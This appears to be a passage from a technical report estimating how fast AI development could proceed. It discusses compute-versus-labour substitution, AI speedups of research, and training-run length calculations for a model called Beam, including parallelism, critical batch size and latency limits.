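Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, enough extra research labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but when it is below 1, progress reaches a ceiling however many researchers join. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they looked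 at how strongly the companies shifted from staff towards compute.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on which input they count. When they counted raw research compute, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. But models grew over the same period, so a test close to the size of the best model needed more compute. When they instead counted the number of these near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

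The data can't show which version is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. In effect, this holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D in 2024 as on its final runs. An error in the assumed ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over the years, because a constant error cancels out of the calculation. The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way.

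In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute is a weaker limit than many economists assume. Sceptics often borrow values of $\sigma$ from other industries, such as 0.7 for American manufacturing. The studies behind these values usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also leave out the effect of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

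Davidson also thinks that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as frontier models grow. Davidson answers that small tests may be enough, and that the number of near-frontier experiments researchers could run fell over the previous decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

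Beam's ladder supports him on the first point, because its small models predicted the loss of a much larger one. But the best number of quality tiers for a small model was not the best for a larger one, which counts against him. His historical argument depends on what happened inside each company. A developer that spends 100 times as much on each model can run as many tests at a thousandth of full size as before, provided that its research budget has also grown 100 times. The worldwide total could therefore fall even if the leading companies ran as many tests as before.

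Davidson's formula shows how much the disagreement matters. It gives compute $K$ and research labour $L$ equal weight and sets both to 1 today:

$$\text{pace of progress} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The table applies it with compute held fixed.

| $\sigma$ | Where the value comes from | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
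|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Near the low end for other industries | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.71 | American manufacturing, rounded | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | Bottom of Davidson's most likely range | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | Top of Davidson's most likely range | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute | 4.6 | No ceiling |

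With unlimited labour, a small change in $\sigma$ can change the possible speedup from sixfold to 32-fold, and 27 observations are too few to tell which is right. With ten times the labour, most values of $\sigma$ give a speedup of between two and five times. For the next successor, the right-hand column matters less than whether $\sigma$ is close to zero. Davidson is cautious about the extreme case, giving a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

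Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten the chain of calculations inside each one. Finishing each experiment sooner requires faster chips or better methods. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, and copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed time limit to see when additional agents stop helping.

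The question was still open in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could hold back progress but leaves this constraint out of its model.

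### Has AI already shortened this stage?

AI systems now do much of the work between experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than choosing a good experiment, but both require getting unfamiliar code running.

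The companies' figures about their own staff are more striking. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had managed 50%.
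- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how long it takes to settle a recipe. Writing code faster shortens only part of the cycle. If two of the four human days in the ten-day example go into writing code, doing that eight times faster cuts the cycle to 8.25 days, a speedup of about 1.2 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports something similar at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code.

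OpenAI's figure shows how quickly its researchers took up AI coding, but the share must have started below 1% to have grown 100-fold. Chips running these coding agents can't run experiments at the same time. If the share is now large, OpenAI must be getting enough from the agents to justify the experiments it gives up.

The result on research decisions is the most relevant to the schedule, because a better choice of experiment can save a whole round. But this is Anthropic's assessment of its own model, and a win rate of 64% doesn't show how much the better choices were worth. Cunningham and colleagues also report that recent models solved few complex debugging problems, although they generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem.

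Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports can be far off. An earlier METR trial found that AI tools in early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down.

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test a stronger claim, that AI progress is already speeding itself up without more staff or chips. In their model, the claim holds only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If productivity grew fourfold over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point. If it grew twofold, as METR's figure implies, it grew by about 4%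 per point. Both rates are below the 15% threshold.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. The fourfold figure would then meet the threshold. They expect the gain per point to be rising, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

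A developer can finish its experiments sooner without crossing that threshold. If AI halved the four days of human work in the ten-day cycle, each round would take eight days, and a chain of ten dependent rounds would shrink from 100 days to 80. To get the chain down to 50 days without faster machines, AI would also have to shorten some experiments or make them unnecessary.

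## Calculating the length of the main training run

Once a developer has settled its recipe, it can estimate the length of the pretraining run by dividing the arithmetic the run needs by the speed at which the cluster does it:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{goodput}}$$

The peak rate is the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second under ideal conditions. Utilisation, or MFU, is the share of that rate used to train the model. Goodput is the share of elapsed time the cluster spends on training steps that the developer keeps. Hardware failures lower goodput because the cluster stops and must repeat the steps since the last checkpoint.

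The total depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, this gives

$$\text{total FLOP} \approx 6ND$$

Someone who used Beam's total parameters instead of its active ones would overestimate the run 21-fold.

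The rule leaves out some arithmetic, mainly in the attention layers, where the model compares tokens with one another. Reflection puts the omission at about 2% of the total for Beam's pretraining. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, gives a more detailed count of $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The rule gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, about 7% less. Errors of this size hardly matter, because utilisation and goodput are much harder to predict.

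### Beam's pretraining run

Beam learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For the peak rate, Reflection uses $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second per GPU, which is Nvidia's figure for 16-bit arithmetic. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the same figure for a different training system on the same generation of chips. At that rate, all 6,144 GPUs together could have done $1.38 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second and finished in under three days. The table adds the losses that the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives.

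| Assumption | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| Every GPU always at its peak rate | 2.8 days |
| 21% utilisation, no lost time | 13.3 days |
| 18% utilisation, no lost time | 15.5 days |
| 18% utilisation, 77.0% goodput | 20.2 days |
| The same, plus 1.7 days of other work on the cluster | 21.9 days |

The 21% that Reflection reports most prominently is the steady rate after the team had optimised its software. The cluster ran more slowly for a while after each restart, which lowered the average over all steps to 18%. Putting only the 21% into the formula gives 13.3 days, which is more than a third shorter than the actual duration.

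The calculation matches the 20.2 days that remain after subtracting the other work. But Reflection lists the 77.0% goodput beside the full 21.9 days and describes it as including such interruptions. If goodput does include them, the formula's result is 1.7 days too short, and average utilisation would have to be 16.6% instead of 18% to produce 21.9 days. The close match with 20.2 days suggests that Reflection left the other work out when it calculated goodput, despite this description.

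Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the formula can predict a run's length. Reflection calculated utilisation with the same rule of six operations per parameter, so the numbers have to agree if the company measured them consistently. A forecaster has to guess utilisation and goodput in advance. Someone who had assumed 40% utilisation and 95% goodput for Beam would have predicted 7.4 days.

Reflection's later experience also suggests it could repeat the run faster. It fixed many of its reliability problems before the final fifth of the steps, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. If goodput had been 92.3% from the start, pretraining would have taken about 16.8 days.

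### What utilisation to assume

At 21% utilisation, each of Beam's GPUs did about $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports $1.23 \times 10^{15}$ per GPU, 2.6 times as many, in a benchmark that trained DeepSeek-V3, a larger mixture-of-experts model, on GB300 systems. At that speed and with the same goodput, Beam's pretraining would have taken 6.6 days.

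This is probably too optimistic for a real run of Beam's size. The benchmark used about a thousand GPUs or fewer, and it forced the router to give every expert an equal share of the tokens, whereas a real router overloads some experts while others wait. But uneven loads can't explain much of the difference late in Beam's run, when the busiest expert received only 1.04 times the average load. Number formats may explain more. Chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the benchmark used 8-bit numbers on older H100s. If it also used them on the GB300s, it had an advantage over Beam, which trained mostly with 16-bit numbers.

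Better software could probably close part of the gap. Reflection found that one routine for rescaling values inside the model was occupying parts of the chip that the communication software needed. Replacing it shortened each step by 10% and saved about two days over the whole run. Arcee, a smaller American developer, upgraded its software while training its largest model and gained about 5%, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

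Apertus provides a check on different hardware. Its main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, or $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per GPU, about 31% of the peak for that generation of chips. On 4,096 GPUs, the run would take 61 days. The developers thought 90 days was realistic for a repeat with all overheads included, a month longer than the estimate based on GPU-hours alone.

Utilisation in pretraining is also a poor guide to utilisation in later stages. Beam's utilisation fell to 13.7% in midtraining with sequences of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with sequences of 512,000. Some of this fall may come from Reflection's counting rule, which ignores the arithmetic in attention. That arithmetic grows with sequence length, so a chip can be busy with necessary work that the figure leaves out.

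An outsider should also take the peak rate and the utilisation from the same source. If one company measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak and another against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, the second will report half the utilisation for an identical run. Combining the first company's utilisation with the second's peak would halve the estimated time.

### A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with $10^{27}$ FLOP, about 300 times as much as Beam's pretraining. It has 200,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, and reaches 40% utilisation with no lost time:

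$$\frac{10^{27}}{200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 145\ \text{days}$$

The run would take 157 days at the 92.3% goodput Reflection reached at the end, 188 days at Beam's overall 77.0%, and 418 days if utilisation also matched Beam's average. With chips as fast as the GB300, it would take 64 days at 40% utilisation and full goodput.

The formula can also test other people's estimates. Josh You estimated that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 GPUs three months. To finish in 90 days, each of 200,000 chips would have to sustain $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. That is 64% of an H100's peak, which would be exceptionally high, but only 29% of a GB300's. The estimate is therefore plausible for newer chips and doubtful for H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

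Doubling the number of chips would halve these times only if utilisation stayed the same. As the number of chips grows, communication between them and limits on batch size eventually reduce utilisation.

### The longest run worth doing

A developer with few chips could train for longer. With 50,000 of the chips in the example, the run would take 579 days. But a competitor could start a year later with better chips and algorithms and still finish on the same day with a better model.

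Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a formula. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget that must finish by a date $T$ and has to choose a starting date $S$. It buys its chips at the start and keeps them until the end. If the computing that a dollar buys grows continuously at a rate $g$, the total computing in the run is proportional to

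$$e^{gS}(T-S)$$

A later start increases the first factor and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives

$$g(T-S) - 1 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T-S = \frac{1}{g}$$

In a run of $L$ days, waiting one more day loses a fraction $1/L$ of the training time, but better chips make the remaining time more productive by a fraction $g$. Waiting is therefore a net gain if the planned run is longer than $1/g$ days.

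Better algorithms work in the same way, because they get more out of each operation. An improvement of $m$ times a year corresponds to a continuous rate of $\ln m$, and the rates for algorithms and hardware add up. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, estimated that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The best length is then

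$$\frac{12}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx 8.6\ \text{months}$$

Their 90% confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The next table shows the effect of changing only that rate.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| None | 40 months |
| 2 times | 12.1 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 6 times | 5.7 months |
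| 10 times | 4.6 months |

Sevilla and colleagues had put the limit at 1.2 years for hardware and algorithms together. They used an older measurement of algorithmic progress from image recognition and warned that the true rate was probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold rate as the high estimate. If AI systems speed up research, the limit falls, because a training recipe fixed at the start of a long run becomes outdated sooner.

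These figures are an upper limit on the sensible length of a run. A developer can train for much less time, as Reflection did when it trained for three weeks. Stopping well short of the limit isn't very wasteful. For the same budget and finishing date, a run that lasts a fraction $x$ of the best length gets a share $xe^{1-x}$ of the best possible effective computing. That share is 82% at half the best length, or about 4.3 months, and 53% at a quarter. At twice the best length it is still 74%, so a run that is much too long isn't disastrous either.

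A developer in a hurry would therefore choose a run shorter than $1/g$. Renting chips also favours shorter runs. A company that can rent as many chips as it likes does best to wait until shortly before its deadline and then use a very large number briefly. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their formula does not apply to such a company when its run needs only a small fraction of the available capacity. They also expect breakdowns and uncertainty about future progress to favour shorter runs.

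### Are frontier runs reaching the ceiling?

Emberson and Edelman looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The models' training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If the trend continues, training time will reach the ceiling in May 2027. The interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so frontier runs could already have reached the ceiling when Beam came out.

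Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, compute per model will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. The trend in past pretraining runs may also break because a developer can improve its model by moving effort from pretraining to post-training, as happened with GPT-5. When that happens, the newest or best model no longer has the longest pretraining run.

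### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch researchers and Harvard students, tests the theory on 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the ceiling at the time, 5.4 months, but was consistent with the others.

The theory was much worse at describing how developers decide. If developers delayed their runs to get better chips, they would mostly train on recent ones. But the average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing per dollar. The theory also implies that shorter runs should use better hardware, because they can start later. The data showed this relationship only in 2016, when there were just four runs. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, an open research group, said they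 didn't plan around future chips or algorithms because both were too hard to predict.

Two assumptions help explain the failure. The first is that hardware improves steadily, but new chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. The second is that the full price of the GPUs counts toward one model, but a developer can keep using them after the run ends. The analysis reports more than 95% confidence that the theory does not describe past decisions and 85% confidence that it will not describe future ones.

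Longer runs in the data got more computing per dollar, but this is weaker evidence that developers could have gained by training for longer still. Computing per dollar is a chip's speed per dollar multiplied by the length of the run, and the lengths differed by several orders of magnitude, so the correlation would be strong almost regardless of how developers made their choices.

The ceiling can hold despite most of these objections. Sevilla and colleagues argue that developers need not calculate the best length, because those whose runs happen to come closest to it will release the models trained with the most compute. The ceiling also depends less on hardware than it used to. With algorithms improving threefold a year, it is still 10.9 months even if hardware never improves. Using old chips therefore has little effect on the 2025 estimate, although unpredictable algorithmic progress might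 have a larger one.

The two datasets lead to different forecasts. The 95 runs did not get longer on average over the years, and extending the trend in each year's longest run gives only 6.6 months in 2030, less than Emberson and Edelman expect for 2027. Their sample is more relevant to the successor of a frontier model because it contains only the largest recent language models, but 38 models are a small basis for a forecast.

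### Adding chips during a run

The basic formula assumes that the cluster stays the same size. If it grows, the length of the run has to be calculated in parts. In the $10^{27}$ FLOP example, 200,000 chips complete about 41% of the work in the first 60 days. If the cluster then gains another 200,000 chips and utilisation stays the same, the remaining work takes about 42 days instead of 85, and the whole run takes 102 days instead of 145.

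Developers have done this on a small scale. Arcee moved its Trinity Nano training run from 256 to 512 GPUs and its Trinity Mini run from 64 to 512, doubling the amount of data per step in both cases to keep the larger clusters busy. Switching hardware partway through can also lengthen training. The EleutherAI researchers claimed that this happened with GPT-4, though OpenAI has not published the details.

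Being able to add chips during the run also changes the ceiling. In the original theory, growing budgets were a strong reason to delay, because a developer that waited could afford a larger cluster. If it can spend new money on extra chips after starting, it has less reason to wait. Emberson and Edelman therefore left growing budgets out of their main estimate.

But the extra chips still run the algorithms chosen at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis in May 2026. If the budget grows while the algorithms stay fixed, much of the computing is done late in the run, with ageing algorithms. With their original rates of progress, the best length is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months for a fixed budget. With the 2025 rates and the 2022 estimate that budgets grow 2.8-fold a year, the same equation gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

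In practice, developers can change part of the recipe during a run. Arcee worried that long documents were filling too many consecutive batches of Trinity Large's training data, so it built a new way of mixing the data. The method worked well enough in small tests that the team introduced it for the last phase of the run. The variation in the model's error from one step to the next fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data changed at the same time. A new architecture would be much harder to introduce halfway, because the existing parameters might not fit it. The more improvements a developer can adopt during a run, the less it gains by delaying the start, and the longer a run can sensibly last.

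## Why adding chips stops shortening the run

The example run of $10^{27}$ FLOP took 145 days on 200,000 chips. If doubling the number of chips always halved the time, 2 million chips would finish it in about two weeks and 200 million in under four hours. But the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, and the more chips share the work, the less arithmetic each one does between exchanges. Eventually, extra chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Some calculations also need the results of earlier ones, so they can't run at the same time, however many chips the developer owns.

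### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers, 52 of them in Beam. Most of the arithmetic in a layer multiplies a large matrix of parameters by a matrix of numbers that represent the tokens. In each training step, a batch of tokens passes forward through the layers to produce predictions. The errors then pass backward through the layers and yield a gradient, which shows how each parameter should change.

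Developers can divide this work in four ways, and large runs usually combine several of them.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
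| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Each token's results, at the boundary with the next group |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token's results, to the chosen experts and back |

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the traffic that each method causes. With data parallelism, every copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter in each step, however small its share of the batch. For a model as large as Beam, that is about a trillion numbers.

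Full copies of the parameters also take up a lot of memory, so many developers store only a slice on each chip and fetch the rest just before they are needed. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, put the traffic at no less than 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. However, the parameters don't depend on the calculation in progress, so the chips can request them early and do other work during much of the transfer.

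Tensor parallelism offers less chance to overlap communication with computation, because the next multiplication depends on the results of the last one. Developers therefore usually keep it within a small group of chips with very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle, since the last group has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. Developers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into pieces and feeding them in one after another. With $p$ groups and $m$ pieces, the idle share is

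$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

Eight groups of chips would be idle 88% of the time with an undivided batch, but 11% with a batch split into 56 pieces. A newer schedule fills all the gaps with gradient calculations that no other group is waiting for. It still needs at least $2p-1$ pieces for $p$ groups, so the batch must be large enough to divide into that many.

Expert parallelism limits the traffic per chip because each token goes to a fixed number of experts (eight in Beam). Developers can therefore spread the experts over more chips than they could use for tensor parallelism. But in every layer that has experts, the chips must send tokens out and get results back. Nvidia warns that small delays add up until the chips can no longer overlap them with arithmetic, and extra GPUs then add no throughput.

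Combining parallelism methods keeps the traffic between chips down, because the number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method divides the work, while the traffic is closer to the sum. For example, Falcon-180B's developers combined 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism to use 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

The wiring between GPUs largely determines where each method is used. Beam's GPUs sat in racks of 72, of which Reflection used 64 for training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each GPU had 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth within its rack, counting both directions, and 400 gigabits per second to other racks. The links inside the rack were about 18 times as fast in each direction. Reflection therefore split the attention layers and experts only among GPUs in the same rack.

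### Why steps and layers stay in sequence

The second layer needs the output of the first, so chips can't process the same token in both at once. Training steps also have to run in order, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one updated. A developer can use a larger batch to get through the same amount of data in fewer steps.

Reflection's figures for the start of pretraining imply a batch of about 50 million tokens, or 3,072 sequences of 16,384 tokens. If the batch size never changed, Beam's roughly 473,000 steps took an average of 2.8 seconds each. Each of the 6,144 GPUs processed an average of 8,192 tokens per step. With ten times as many GPUs and the same batch, each would have processed about 820.

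Increasing the batch along with the number of chips avoids this problem, but only up to a point. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, so doubling the batch cuts the number of steps the model needs by about half. Once the estimate is precise, enlarging the batch further barely improves it. The critical batch size is the point where the returns start to diminish quickly.

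McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off in 2018. If their formula applies to a whole run, a batch of $b$ tokens and a critical batch size of $b_{\text{crit}}$ give

$$\text{steps} = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{b_{\text{crit}}}{b}\right), \qquad \text{tokens} = D_{\min}\left(1+\frac{b}{b_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

Here $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and $D_{\min}$ is the number of tokens with a very small one.

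| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Tokens, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the critical size | 5 | 1.25 |
| The critical size | 2 | 2 |
| Four times the critical size | 1.25 | 5 |

A developer who quadruples the batch from the critical size needs four times as many chips to keep each step equally short, but the run finishes only 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times as much data. Even an infinite batch could only halve the number of steps needed at the critical size.

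### How large is the critical batch?

Developers used to estimate the critical batch size from the amount of noise in the gradients, a method that assumes a simpler optimiser than the ones used to train language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly on two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from different points in training and trained each one for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical size was the largest batch that didn't noticeably increase the model's error.

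The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. Model size made little difference. The older method of estimating it gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

These results suggest starting with a small batch and increasing it early in the run. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, training took 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower error. Training time could also fall by nearly 43% if the developer added enough chips to process the larger batches as quickly as the small ones.

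Another way to predict the critical size is from the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) found that it follows a power law in the number of tokens, and quotes an earlier fit for a model with 302 million parameters:

$$b_{\text{crit}} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

For Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 44 million, close to the batch size of 50 million that Reflection used. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Beam is far larger than the model used for the fit and Reflection doesn't say it chose its batch size this way.

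The fit may also underestimate the critical batch size for some training methods. For 10.4 billion tokens it predicts about 1.2 million, but in a small experiment with that much data, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality up to 2 million, the largest batch it tested. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the Muon optimiser allows a larger critical batch than the widely used AdamW.

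It is unclear how far the critical batch size keeps growing. The power law implies that longer runs can use ever larger batches, but Merrill and colleagues saw growth stop within a single run. They say it is unclear whether their curve fits the power law. None of these experiments used a frontier model.

### The latency floor

Even a tiny calculation or message between chips takes some time to start. These delays set a minimum training time that adding chips cannot reduce.

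Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived this minimum for a simplified model with $L$ blocks of layers. Each block needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, one after another. If each takes at least $t$ seconds, a training step takes at least $4Lt$. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train a model with $N$ parameters on about $20N$ tokens, which takes $20N/b$ steps with a batch of $b$ tokens. The duration is therefore at least

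$$\frac{20N}{b} \times 4Lt = \frac{80NLt}{b}$$

They used 9 microseconds for $t$. The smallest multiplications took about 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100, and a message between chips adds a similar delay. They also assumed 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens.

In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a $10^{27}$ FLOP run corresponds to about 2.9 trillion parameters under the same rule. The floor is then

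$$\frac{80 \times (2.9 \times 10^{12}) \times 100 \times (9 \times 10^{-6})}{4 \times 10^{6}} \approx 52{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 14 hours. This is arithmetic on their assumptions, not a duration that anyone has achieved. Finishing the 145-day example in that time would take about 48 million chips even if utilisation stayed at 40%, and it would in fact fall sharply.

The floor depends heavily on the batch size and on how much data the developer uses. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, 50 times what the usual rule recommends. For the same total compute, more tokens per parameter means a smaller model and more steps. The next table uses the same 100 blocks and 9 microseconds.

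| Tokens per parameter | Floor with a batch of 4 million | Floor with a batch of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 hours | 1.1 hours |
| About 1,000, as in Beam | 4.3 days | 8 hours |

For Beam, with 52 layers and 473,000 steps, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 15 minutes. Real layers need more operations in sequence than the simplified layers in the calculation, so the true minimum is higher. But Beam's cluster spent about 15.5 days on the steps that Reflection kept, roughly 1,500 times the calculated minimum.

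### When efficiency starts to fall

Well before a run reaches the latency floor, chips start to lose efficiency because they can't move data quickly enough. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length $d$ takes about $d^3$ multiplications and moves about $3d^2$ numbers. If the developer splits the work among more chips by halving the sides, each piece needs an eighth of the multiplications but a quarter of the data, so the data moved per multiplication doubles.

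An H100 can do about 300 multiply-add operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. If the matrices it multiplies have sides shorter than about 900, its arithmetic units have to wait for data. Links between chips are slower than memory, so when matrices are split across chips, each chip's piece has to be even larger to keep the arithmetic units busy during transfers.

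The same problem arises when chips fetch their parameters from one another. Fan and colleagues show that whether a chip can finish these transfers while it calculates depends on the number of tokens each expert processes, not on the size of its matrices. Suppose that a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and meanwhile spends 4 milliseconds fetching the next parameters. If the developer divides the same batch among four times as many chips, each one calculates for 2.5 milliseconds, but the transfer still takes 4. The step becomes 2.5 times faster instead of four times, and adding more chips doesn't shorten it further until the links improve.

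Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these effects for three generations of Nvidia GPUs. For each size of run, their program searched the ways of dividing the work for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. They counted scaling as efficient until utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

With H100s in groups of eight, efficiency fell below that level at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for a dense model and $7 \times 10^{28}$ for a sparse one, such as a mixture of experts. For dense models, the older A100 reached a slightly higher limit, $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more than data movement speed from the A100 to the H100. At about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, latency made a three-month run impossible at any efficiency.

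These limits also show how short a smaller run can be. Chips need pieces of a minimum size to work efficiently, so the number that can share a dense run is proportional to $bN/L$. Over a time $T$, those chips deliver compute in proportion to $bNT/L$. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the run needs compute in proportion to $N^2$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{largest efficient run} \propto \left(\frac{bT}{L}\right)^2$$

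If $b/L$ stays constant, halving the time cuts the largest efficient run to a quarter. For $10^{27}$ FLOP on H100s, the shortest efficient duration is therefore about

$$91\ \text{days} \times \sqrt{\frac{10^{27}}{2 \times 10^{28}}} \approx 20\ \text{days}$$

This is again arithmetic on their assumptions, since they simulated runs of three months. It gives a scale for judging the 145-day example.

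| Duration of a $10^{27}$ FLOP run | What sets it | H100-class chips at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 145 days | The size of the cluster in the example | 200,000 |
| About 20 days | Efficiency starts to fall | About 1.4 million |
| About 14 hours | Latency floor | About 48 million, if utilisation could hold |

A developer with 200,000 chips could therefore still gain a lot by adding more. Beyond about 1.4 million, the returns diminish. While bandwidth is the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would make the run only four to five times faster. Once latency is the limit, adding chips would not make the run any faster.

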